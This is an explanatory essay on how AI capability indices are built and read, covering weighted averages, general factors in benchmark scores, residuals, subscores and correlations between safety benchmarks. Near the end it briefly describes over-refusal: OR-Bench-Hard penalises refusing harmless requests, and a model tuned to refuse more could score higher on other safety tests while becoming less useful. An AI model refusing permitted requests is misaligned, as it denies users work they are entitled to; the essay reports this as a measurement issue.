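A weighted average like the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is easier to check by hand than a fitted index, but Artificial Analysis has to replace tests as they become too easy for models, and each replacement changes the scale.

Version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. It also changed the models' order. On version 3.0, according to Aigazine, Gemini 3 Pro tied with GPT-5.2 for first place, three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. On version 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro was one point behind Opus.

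A later revision closed a gap between two models whose weights anyone can download. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the ranking from 7 June 2026, with MiniMax M3 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 3.2 points. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 and scored both at 44. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the August update to version 4.1.1 as minor, with slightly higher scores and largely the same ranking.

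Before the September revision, GPT-6 Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index. The revision, version 4.3, adopted a newer Terminal-Bench and added a test of workflow automation. Artificial Analysis then scored Astra at 53 and Sol at 47. The evidence for a general improvement therefore went from a tie to a 6-point lead because the tests changed.

Raschka (2026) warns that score differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. His online gallery of model designs stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately. In early November 2026, only 15 of its 110 entries had a total score on version 5.0. A fitted index can keep older models on the same scale as new ones without retesting them, so it is more useful for tracking long-run trends.

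A weighted average also needs a common unit. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces a chess-style rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1, then gives that score a 15% weight. A 100-point gain in the rating therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled that. The ECI avoids this choice by leaving out chess-style ratings.

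### What an average can hide

Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall on version 5.0 of the index. Raschka's breakdown gives it 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for the general category, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score but suit quite different users.

An average can hide a complete failure on one ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores models on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. The total rose sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while long-term memory storage, the ability to keep newly learned information, stayed at or near zero. A model that scores zero on one ability can still total as much as 90 out of 100.

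That is a poor rule when one weakness can ruin the whole job. An assistant on a months-long project may be useless if it can't remember what it learned last week, however good it is at mathematics. A geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, penalises such weaknesses. Mistral Large 4's geometric mean across its four categories is 23.7, slightly below the ordinary mean. If the science score were 1 instead of 13, the ordinary mean would fall by only 3 points, to 23, but the geometric mean would drop to 12.5.

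The penalty makes the index sensitive to small changes in low scores. Raising the science score from 1 to 2 would lift the geometric mean by 19%, and on a small test such a change could easily be luck. A single zero would reduce the whole index to zero, even if a fault in the test caused it. Artificial Analysis uses strict rules inside some of its tests, where they are easier to justify. For example, a model gets no credit for an automation task if it breaks a safeguard, or for a FrontierCode task if it fails an essential check. The firm then averages across tests, so strength in one can still make up for weakness in another.

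### From index to time horizon

An index value is easier to interpret if it predicts something more concrete. Ho and colleagues compared theirs with METR's time horizons, which come from software tasks. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

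The line had an R² of 0.85, so it accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizons. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data to fit a line in the same way, and their median R² was 0.62. Six of them had a higher R² than the index, but those fits used at most 13 models, about half as many as the index covered. FrontierMath, one of the six, had an R² of 0.97 on only about ten models.

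Under this formula, a year's progress of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. (The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives four.) The researchers extrapolate to a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. This extrapolation assumes that a line fitted to models no more capable than GPT-5 also holds for much more capable models.

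The R² is high largely because the models span a wide range of capability. Both measures rise from one generation to the next, so even a rough index will predict that GPT-5 has a longer time horizon than GPT-4. Predicting the horizon of one new model is harder. If the models in the comparison were about as spread out as the 17 notable models whose capabilities Ho and colleagues list, an R² of 0.85 would leave a typical error of a factor of 1.8. For GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, with a 95% range of roughly one to nine hours.

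Differences between close rivals are smaller than that error. GPT-5's lead of 0.14 units over OpenAI's earlier model o3 corresponds to a predicted time horizon 1.7 times as long. For a group of models whose capabilities typically differ from the group's average by only 0.1 units, the same line with the same errors would have an R² of about 0.3. Training a new model mainly on long software tasks could also make its time horizon far longer than its index value would suggest.

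## Why benchmark scores rise together

A single number like the ECI can predict a model's scores on very different tests only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers have studied this tendency with methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose eight models take three benchmarks, with these invented results:

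| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| B | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| D | 25 | 15 | 45 |
| E | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| F | 75 | 55 | 55 |
| G | 65 | 75 | 55 |
| H | 65 | 55 | 75 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In this table, coding and mathematics correlate at 0.87, coding and science at 0.81, and mathematics and science at 0.74. A correlation matrix lists these values for every pair of benchmarks. Psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold when all the correlations are positive.

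Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. The analysis usually starts by rescaling every benchmark to have a variance of 1, so three benchmarks have a total variance of 3. In this table, the first component weights the three benchmarks almost equally and has a variance of 2.61, or 87% of the total.

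The share of the first component depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how strongly they correlate. If *K* benchmarks all correlate at *r*, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 67% of the variance in scores with three benchmarks and 51% with forty. With three unrelated benchmarks, it would still explain 33%. To decide how many components to take seriously, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component in random data of the same shape.

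Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. In the simplest version, the rescaled score on benchmark *k* is

zₖ = λₖF + uₖ

*F* is a hidden factor that affects all the benchmarks, λₖ is a benchmark's loading on it, and uₖ is everything specific to that benchmark, including error. If the uₖ are independent of each other, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. The loadings that fit the table are 0.97 for coding, 0.89 for mathematics and 0.83 for science, so the correlation between coding and science is 0.97 × 0.83, or 0.81. The factor explains a share of each benchmark's variance equal to the square of its loading, which is 94% for coding and 69% for science.

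A general factor is one that accounts for most of the shared variation in benchmark scores. When a new model is higher on this factor than its predecessor, scores should rise on every benchmark with a positive loading. The part of each gain that comes from the general factor is its general component.

### What the score tables show

Early studies disagreed about how many factors were needed. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They chose three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance and which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). BBQ, a bias test, had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. But the comprehension and reasoning factors had a correlation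 of 0.51, and Kearns points out that comprehension was also closely correlated with model size. The sample was small, many of the models were different sizes of the same design, and the three-factor model fitted poorly.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) had far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates and kept 591 models with scores on twelve tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. A general factor explained 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it, for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, but that statistical model failed. The version that worked had only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

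The comparison with people is only a loose one, partly because nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, the general knowledge test, and three composites of its subjects correlated at 0.98 or more with each other. Many tests were also much longer than a person could sit through, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. Among the six shortest, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two small sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics section, so a low correlation doesn't always mean that two tests require different skills.

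More recent benchmarks show much the same pattern. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (15 according to its newsletter) using rank correlations, which consider only the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A coding test therefore predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as its rank on another coding test. Some pairs had only five models in common, though, and random rankings of five models would give a correlation of 0.7 or higher about one time in nine.

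Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using results from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variation on each benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) similarly reports that the first component explained 79% of the variance for a set of frontier models.

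*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses this pattern to predict benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Predictions based on two dimensions worked best, with a median error of 4.6 points. The first dimension was again general capability, and all 133 benchmarks had positive weights on it.

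### Models from different years

These correlations can be misleading because they compare models from different generations. In the invented table, suppose models A to D came out in spring 2024 and models E to H in spring 2026. The correlations within each group are very different from those across all eight:

| Pair of benchmarks | All eight models | A to D only | E to H only |
|---|---|---|---|
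| Coding and mathematics | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding and science | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics and science | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |

Among the 2024 models, A and B are the better coders, but A is good at mathematics and B is bad at it. C and D are the weaker coders, and they also differ in mathematics, with C good and D bad. So once you know when a model was released, you can't use its coding ability to predict its mathematical ability. The factor analysis of all eight models found a strong general factor, which in this example is the release date.

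Both sets of correlations are correct, but they apply to different comparisons. Coding scores are a safe guide to whether a 2026 model beats a 2024 model at mathematics, but not to which of two models from the same month is better at it. Reading a surprising gain is closer to the second case, because the evaluator has already allowed for the usual trend and wants to explain the rest. An evaluator who took the variances for signal extraction from the pooled table would treat 94% of a coding surprise as general, when the correct figure within a season is zero.

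Newer models tend to be more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI cites the link between capability and date as a reason to be cautious about its own figures. The models in METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only recent models is more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks.

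Differences in model size can also make benchmark scores rise together. The typical entry in Ilić and Gignac's data was only about five months old, but some models had over a thousand times as many parameters as others. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time. The study covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025, 19 of which had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests, a coding test and a science test. The first component explained 90% of the variance across these 19 models. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks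 remained positive, averaging 0.71.

Pooling models from different release dates inflates the general factor but doesn't create all of it, because models that beat the trend over time on one benchmark tend to beat it on the others. Some of this may still reflect size or budget, since adjusting for release date doesn't remove the differences between a large model and a cheap one released on the same day.

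### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also claims that the general factor has weakened since early 2024. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks. Among seven released over the next six months, it explained 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, arguing that developers first took the same approach, building larger models and training them on more text, and then diverged as some added reasoning training, code-specific training or new architectures.

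Seven models per period are too few to establish this. If all the benchmarks were equally correlated, shares of 92% and 77% would correspond to correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models in each group, a difference that size for any one pair of benchmarks is smaller than its standard error. Averaging over all ten pairs helps less than it would if the pairs were independent, because each period's ten correlations come from the same seven models.

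A fall in correlations could also have another explanation. The earlier group ranged from Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. By the later period, average scores had risen from 59% to 80%, and models were nearing the maximum score on the easier tests. When scores bunch near the top, small errors make up more of the remaining differences, so correlations fall even if abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer recognises that saturated benchmarks lose their value for factor analysis, but the comparison between periods doesn't correct for this.

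For models released after September 2024, the share falls to 64%, but this figure comes from only four models and four of the benchmarks, and Krakauer describes it as suggestive. No second component passed the test in any sample large enough for parallel analysis. Krakauer also emphasizes a "rotation" in the general factor when DeepSeek V3 joins the sample. The benchmark weights shift by 6.4 degrees, which is large compared with other steps, but the old and new weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions.

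Subtracting the first component from benchmark scores can itself produce negative correlations, so the ones Krakauer finds do not by themselves show that models trade one ability against another. After subtracting the component from 19 models' scores, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and concludes that improvement in one area comes at the expense of another. But when the component weights five benchmarks about equally, the remainders for each model must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

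The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative than the average because they suggest narrower factors beneath the general one. After adjusting for date, competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and coding (0.53). Models that were unusually good at coding also tended to be good at science, so these results don't show that a developer who improves coding will make science performance worse.

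### One ability, or many improved at once?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. Its author, Burnham, calls them the "deep" and "contingent" worlds.

In the deep world, one underlying ability determines a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve the model by raising this ability, which makes it better at everything. In the contingent world, a model has many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them. Burnham points out that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

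Burnham looked for differences in the data behind the ECI, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Burnham estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, and the weights listed for it were all positive and fairly even. This share is smaller than in the other studies, but the mix of benchmarks was different and many scores were missing.

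The second component was only borderline significant. Its weights were positive for agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, such as operating a computer or building a factory in the game Factorio, and negative for two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham could not explain this pattern until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

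A model with a high score on this component is better at agentic tasks, relative to vision and mathematics, than you would expect from its general level. It may still be good at mathematics in absolute terms. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a partly similar pattern in a larger table. Four of the five top models on their second dimension were Claudes, and competition mathematics was at the opposite end. Coding was at the Claude end, but agentic web search was at the other end with mathematics.

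Burnham takes the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a similar effort there. Burnham considers it stronger evidence that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be wasteful if any improvement spread to everything. But developers might spend this way and still get large benefits in other areas.

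Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, provide evidence that benchmark scores reflect both a general factor and factors specific to each benchmark. They fitted these factors to answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. Larger models scored consistently higher on the general factor. After accounting for that factor, size had little reliable effect on most of the benchmark-specific factors, with a knowledge test as the main exception. Models trained to follow instructions, by contrast, scored much higher on the factor for an instruction-following test and lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, although the MuSR result was less stable.

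Scale therefore looks like the kind of cause we would expect in the deep world, and specialised training like the kind we would expect in the contingent world. This evidence comes from comparing existing models rather than from experiments, so other differences between the models could explain part of the pattern. Developers also often change both scale and specialised training in a new release.

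### How to tell the two worlds apart

A stronger correlation among models of the same age would not settle the question. In the contingent world, a developer with more money can afford to improve more abilities, so its models will beat other models of the same age on most tests. Krakauer's date-adjusted general factor is compatible with this explanation.

An experiment would be more informative. Developers could train one model further on a single domain, then test it in others. Its scores would rise in all of those domains in the deep world, but only in the trained domain in the contingent world. If the truth is a mixture, the size of the gains in the other domains would show how much improvement spreads.

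Burnham suggests a test that doesn't require access to training. Researchers could find an unusual benchmark whose answers have not leaked and see whether it correlates with general capability. It should correlate in the deep world, even though no developer has worked on it. However, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known unusual tests may be unrepresentative.

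Haznitrama and colleagues' results show how hard such a test is to interpret. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, and the models' combined scores on these correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. One part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. This is weak evidence for the contingent world, because with ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The puzzles also came from a public dataset, so developers may have trained on them.

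The next aggregate gain would mean different things in the two worlds. In the earlier example with ten benchmarks, the average rose 2 points more than expected, and the estimate of the general component was 1.86 points. In the deep world, 1.86 points is also the best estimate for an eleventh domain that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, the usual correlation may hold if the developer worked on that domain, but otherwise the best estimate is zero.

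Old correlations are also a less reliable guide to the future in the contingent world, because they would reflect how developers have divided their effort. A company that put most of its budget into coding could break them within one release. An evaluator still using the old variances would then attribute too much of the coding gain to general progress and expect improvements elsewhere that never came. In the deep world, a change of priorities would matter much less.

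### A factor describes a population

An older objection to treating a general factor as a cause is that the factor summarises how models differ from one another, using correlations that can't be calculated from a single model's scores. Krakauer borrows psychology's distinction between the general factor as a statistical regularity, which is well established in people, and general intelligence as a single capacity inside the mind, which remains a theory.

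The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability behind them. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and every test draws on a random 75 of them. Two tests will share about 56 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.75, close to the average that Ilić and Gignac found. Factor analysis would produce a strong general factor, but it would reflect only the overlap between tests. Benchmarks could overlap in the same way, since most require a model to read instructions, keep track of details and produce an answer in the right format.

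Conversely, a powerful general ability that every model had to the same degree would not appear as a factor, because factor analysis can detect only differences among models.

The population of AI models also differs from a sample of people. Companies build each model to improve on the last, train it on much of the same internet text as their rivals use, and choose their targets with known benchmarks in mind. Many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few original models. A general factor found in such a population can predict the scores of another model built in much the same way, whatever causes the factor, but there is less reason to trust its predictions for a model built differently.

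## Testing whether a gain is specific to one capability

Because benchmark scores rise together, most of an ordinary gain on a coding or cyber test will reflect general improvement. To find gains specific to one capability, an evaluator has to predict a model's score on the test from its other results and know how far off such predictions usually are.

### Comparing a score with its prediction

The simplest method uses the residual, the gap between a model's actual score and the score its general capability predicts. If the ECI's formula predicts 50% and the model scores 58%, the residual is 8 percentage points.

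Ho and colleagues used residuals to see whether developers were optimising for different things. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

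A residual is weak evidence of a specific gain, partly because ordinary prediction errors are large. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. If scores on such a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical error is 11 points, so a residual of 8 would not be unusual. A residual can also come from a badly fitted curve. If the curve is too shallow, every strong model will beat its prediction. The index also includes the benchmark being predicted, so an unusually high coding score raises the model's predicted coding score and makes the residual too small.

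To judge whether a gain is specific to one capability, an evaluator has to compare the old and new models' residuals, the differences between their actual and predicted scores. Suppose an old model and its successor both score 8 points above their predicted scores on a coding test. The successor is unusually good at coding for its level, but none of its gain over the old model was specific to coding.

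Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models in most generations, including recent ones, have done better at software engineering than their general level implies. We would expect a steady lead like this if their coding and general ability had improved together. In mathematics, Claude models used to fall further below their general level, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are within 1 point of it. A closing gap is better evidence of specific progress than a steady lead, though a change of a few points is small compared with the uncertainty in the index.

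These comparisons use domain versions of the ECI, which apply the same method to the benchmarks of one field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The 5-point gap is a residual in units of capability. It is less noisy than a residual from a single benchmark because Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in each domain. The Cyber ECI also uses cyber tests from outside the general index, so it can cover models that have no general ECI, but we can't calculate a gap for those models.

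Epoch AI scales each domain index to match the general index. The domain values can therefore show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether models overall are improving faster at mathematics than at other skills. If every developer made a breakthrough in mathematics in the same year, the scaling would largely hide it.

Some domain indices mostly test general capabilities by design. In Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, engineering knowledge makes up 30% of the Engineering Index, and tests of science, reasoning, coding and office work make up the other 70%. A model that gets better at reasoning will score higher on this index even if it hasn't learned any engineering.

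### Removing size and release date

Another approach is to remove a known cause of shared gains before looking for gains specific to one capability. Kearns did this for model size with 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that range from detecting sarcasm to working out what shape a piece of code draws. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across subtasks. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the tendency of subtask scores to rise together, but most of that tendency remains.

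Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model". Unlike in an ordinary factor analysis, its factors depend on model size, and scores follow an S-curve instead of a straight line. In the ordinary analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a proxy for model size.

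The thesis's own results don't support that conclusion well. When Kearns used the S-curve but left size out, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the S-curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. On subtasks left out of the fit, the structured model's predictions had a lower average error than those of a method based on principal components. But it did better on only 12 of the 19, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

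Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so researchers adjust for release date instead. This adjustment, as in Krakauer's study, keeps only each model's distance from a benchmark's trend over time, which shows how the model differs from others released around the same time. It also removes real progress, since newer models benefit from better data and methods.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu used date adjustment to test whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything separate from general ability. The scores, taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, covered 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Of these, 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks. The four economic benchmarks were GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests of agents that use tools, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Zhu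 wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds about an hour before capturing the data.

In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by the benchmarks, and release date predicted about half of the variation in that factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. Zhu's plan required a 15-point drop, so the hypothesis narrowly failed. Zhu based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, taking the fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of removing size.

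The uncertainty in the drop matters more than the near miss. The 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop could be zero or twice the estimate. When Zhu kept only one row for each of 89 distinct models, the drop was 24.1 points. The data are not enough to determine how much of the general factor is a shared trend over time.

The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. Zhu had decided in advance to count factors by parallel analysis, and only one factor passed after date adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But AA-Omniscience (a test of broad knowledge) and a set of hard coding tasks also loaded most heavily on that factor, so "economic" isn't an obvious name for it.

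### Predicting a hidden benchmark

In the second test, Zhu tried to predict models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. Zhu summarised those eleven scores in two ways, as a plain average and as scores on three factors. Each time, Zhu fitted the prediction method to four-fifths of the models and tested it on the rest. If the benchmarks measured only one general ability plus error, the three factors should predict no better than the average.

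The three factors predicted economic scores modestly better than the average did, explaining 81% of the variation compared with 77%. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the average's error. Predictions improved for three of the four benchmarks individually. For the fourth, τ²-Bench, the interval included zero.

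The result holds for two linear prediction methods but reverses for two based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups. With the tree methods, using three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result deserves more weight because the tree methods did worse than the linear ones even with the plain average, and 96 models is a small sample for them. However, Zhu's plan didn't specify which method would count.

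The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. Models therefore seem to differ in more than one way, but economic skill is not clearly one of them. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could help predict it. To test directly whether economic skill is one of the ways models differ, Zhu would have had to hide all four at once.

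Only one factor passed parallel analysis, even though several predict better than one, because parallel analysis is a much stricter test. Here a second component needed a variance of more than 1.57 to pass, and it had 0.91. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed almost two-thirds of that remainder to pass.

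A component too small to pass can still contain useful information. The prediction test is more sensitive to such a component because it compares two predictions for the same models, so their shared errors cancel. Both results are consistent with models differing mainly in one general ability and also in smaller ways.

Held-out prediction also shows how large a residual must be to be meaningful. On GDPval, the three factors explained 88% of the variation, so the typical error was about 0.35 standard deviations. Grok 4.3, run without reasoning, scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, more than three times the typical error. But if the errors are normally distributed, there is about a one in eleven chance that at least one of 96 models would miss by that much. An evaluator who searches a whole leaderboard for surprising models will usually find some.

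### When a subscore adds to the total

Exam boards face a similar problem when they decide whether to report separate marks for algebra and geometry alongside a total. In *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (2014), Feinberg and Wainer note that a subscore isn't worth reporting if it is too unreliable to trust or adds no information beyond the total.

Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a test that uses mean squared error to determine whether the observed subscore or the total score better predicts a student's true subscore, meaning the subscore without measurement error. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, calls this arguably one of the most popular ways to judge subscores and says evaluators can add a significance test to it.

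The calculation uses reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences. If we predict the true subscore from the observed one, we remove a share of its variance equal to the subscore's reliability. If we predict it from the total, we remove

ρ² × (reliability of the total)

where ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The subscore adds value if its reliability is the larger of the two numbers.

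Suppose a short cyber test has a reliability of 0.70. A general index has a reliability of 0.95, and its true value correlates at 0.95 with true cyber ability. The index then explains 0.95² × 0.95, or 0.86, of the variance in true cyber ability, while the cyber test explains only 0.70. The general index is therefore a better guide to a model's cyber ability than the cyber test is. The cyber test would be the better guide only if the correlation between the index's true value and true cyber ability were below about 0.86.

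The cyber test can still help if its score is combined with the total, as in some of the estimates Haberman considers. In this example, the two together would remove 89% of the variance, assuming their errors are independent.

Measuring cyber-specific skill with the cyber test is much harder. In the example, general ability accounts for about 90% of the variance in true cyber ability, so only about 10% is specific. The test's error variance is more than four times that specific variance. Even if the evaluator knew each model's general level exactly, specific skill would account for less than a fifth of the variance in the residuals.

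These results also depend on which models are in the comparison. Suppose the true cyber variance is 100, of which 90 is general and 10 specific, and that error adds 43 to the cyber test and 5 to the general index. These numbers are close to those in the example. Models released in the same month will usually differ much less in general ability, so suppose the general variance among them is only 5. The specific variance and the errors can stay the same:

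| | All models | Models released together |
|---|---|---|
| General variance | 90 | 5 |
| Specific variance | 10 | 10 |
| Share of true cyber variance removed by the cyber test | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Share removed by the general index | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Among models released together, the cyber test is the better guide, although neither is good. Tripling the number of similar tasks in the cyber test would remove about half of the variance. Zhu similarly observes that a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely by release date, whereas a buyer chooses between models available at the same time. But a narrow release window contains few models, so the evaluator has less data for estimating the variances.

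### Gains on safety benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to claims of progress in AI safety by comparing safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute. A developer could therefore build a larger model and present its higher safety scores as an advance in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. It proposes that safety research focus on goals that researchers can separate empirically from progress in general capability.

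A high correlation is a reason to doubt that safety work caused a gain, but the model may still be safer. If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, its users benefit whatever the cause. A correlation across models of different ages may also be much weaker among models released around the same time.

Later work suggests that "safety" covers several different things. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models consistently, while benchmarks with the same safety label (refusal, safety detection or bias) often had correlations near or below zero. They caution that low correlations don't make these bad benchmarks, since the concepts may have several dimensions.

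*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor fitted the results poorly and explained 47% of the variance, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three was how strictly a model refuses requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests, correlated negatively with the other benchmarks related to this factor. A developer could raise the average score on those other benchmarks by making a model refuse more, but this would make the model less useful.

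Small samples can also produce patterns that disappear when more models are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests for agents, including AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent refuses harmful tasks, and R-Judge, which measures whether a model can judge the risks in records of what agents did. Among seven models, those that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. If seven models were ranked at random on both tests, a correlation of at least that strength, positive or negative, would appear about one time in seven.

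The same study found that AgentHarm's weight on the first principal component had the opposite sign from the weights of the general capability measures, but only when Meta's models were included. Had the result held without them, it would have been a notable exception to the pattern in *Safetywashing*. The researchers decided not to infer a safety factor.

### Indices with several dimensions

An index with several dimensions estimates specific abilities directly instead of leaving them in the residuals. One example is the bifactor model, which has a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark.

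Hardy and colleagues used a bifactor model to separate the effects of size and specialised training, and compared it with five other structures. They used AUC to measure how well each predicted held-out answers. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher chance of success to a question the AI got right than to one it got wrong. The bifactor model scored 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a single general factor. A model with six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, also scored 0.95 but was much worse at explaining why the benchmarks correlate.

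The most flexible structure, a bifactor model whose specific factors could correlate, matched the correlations best, but its AUC on the held-back answers was only 0.77, a sign that it had fitted chance patterns. An evaluator who adds dimensions until the residuals look small may also fit chance patterns.

A benchmark's factor also isn't the same as a capability. If an index contains only one coding benchmark, the factor model can't separate skill at coding from skill at that benchmark's format. Hardy and colleagues found that some questions remained correlated under every structure they tried, so the errors weren't independent.

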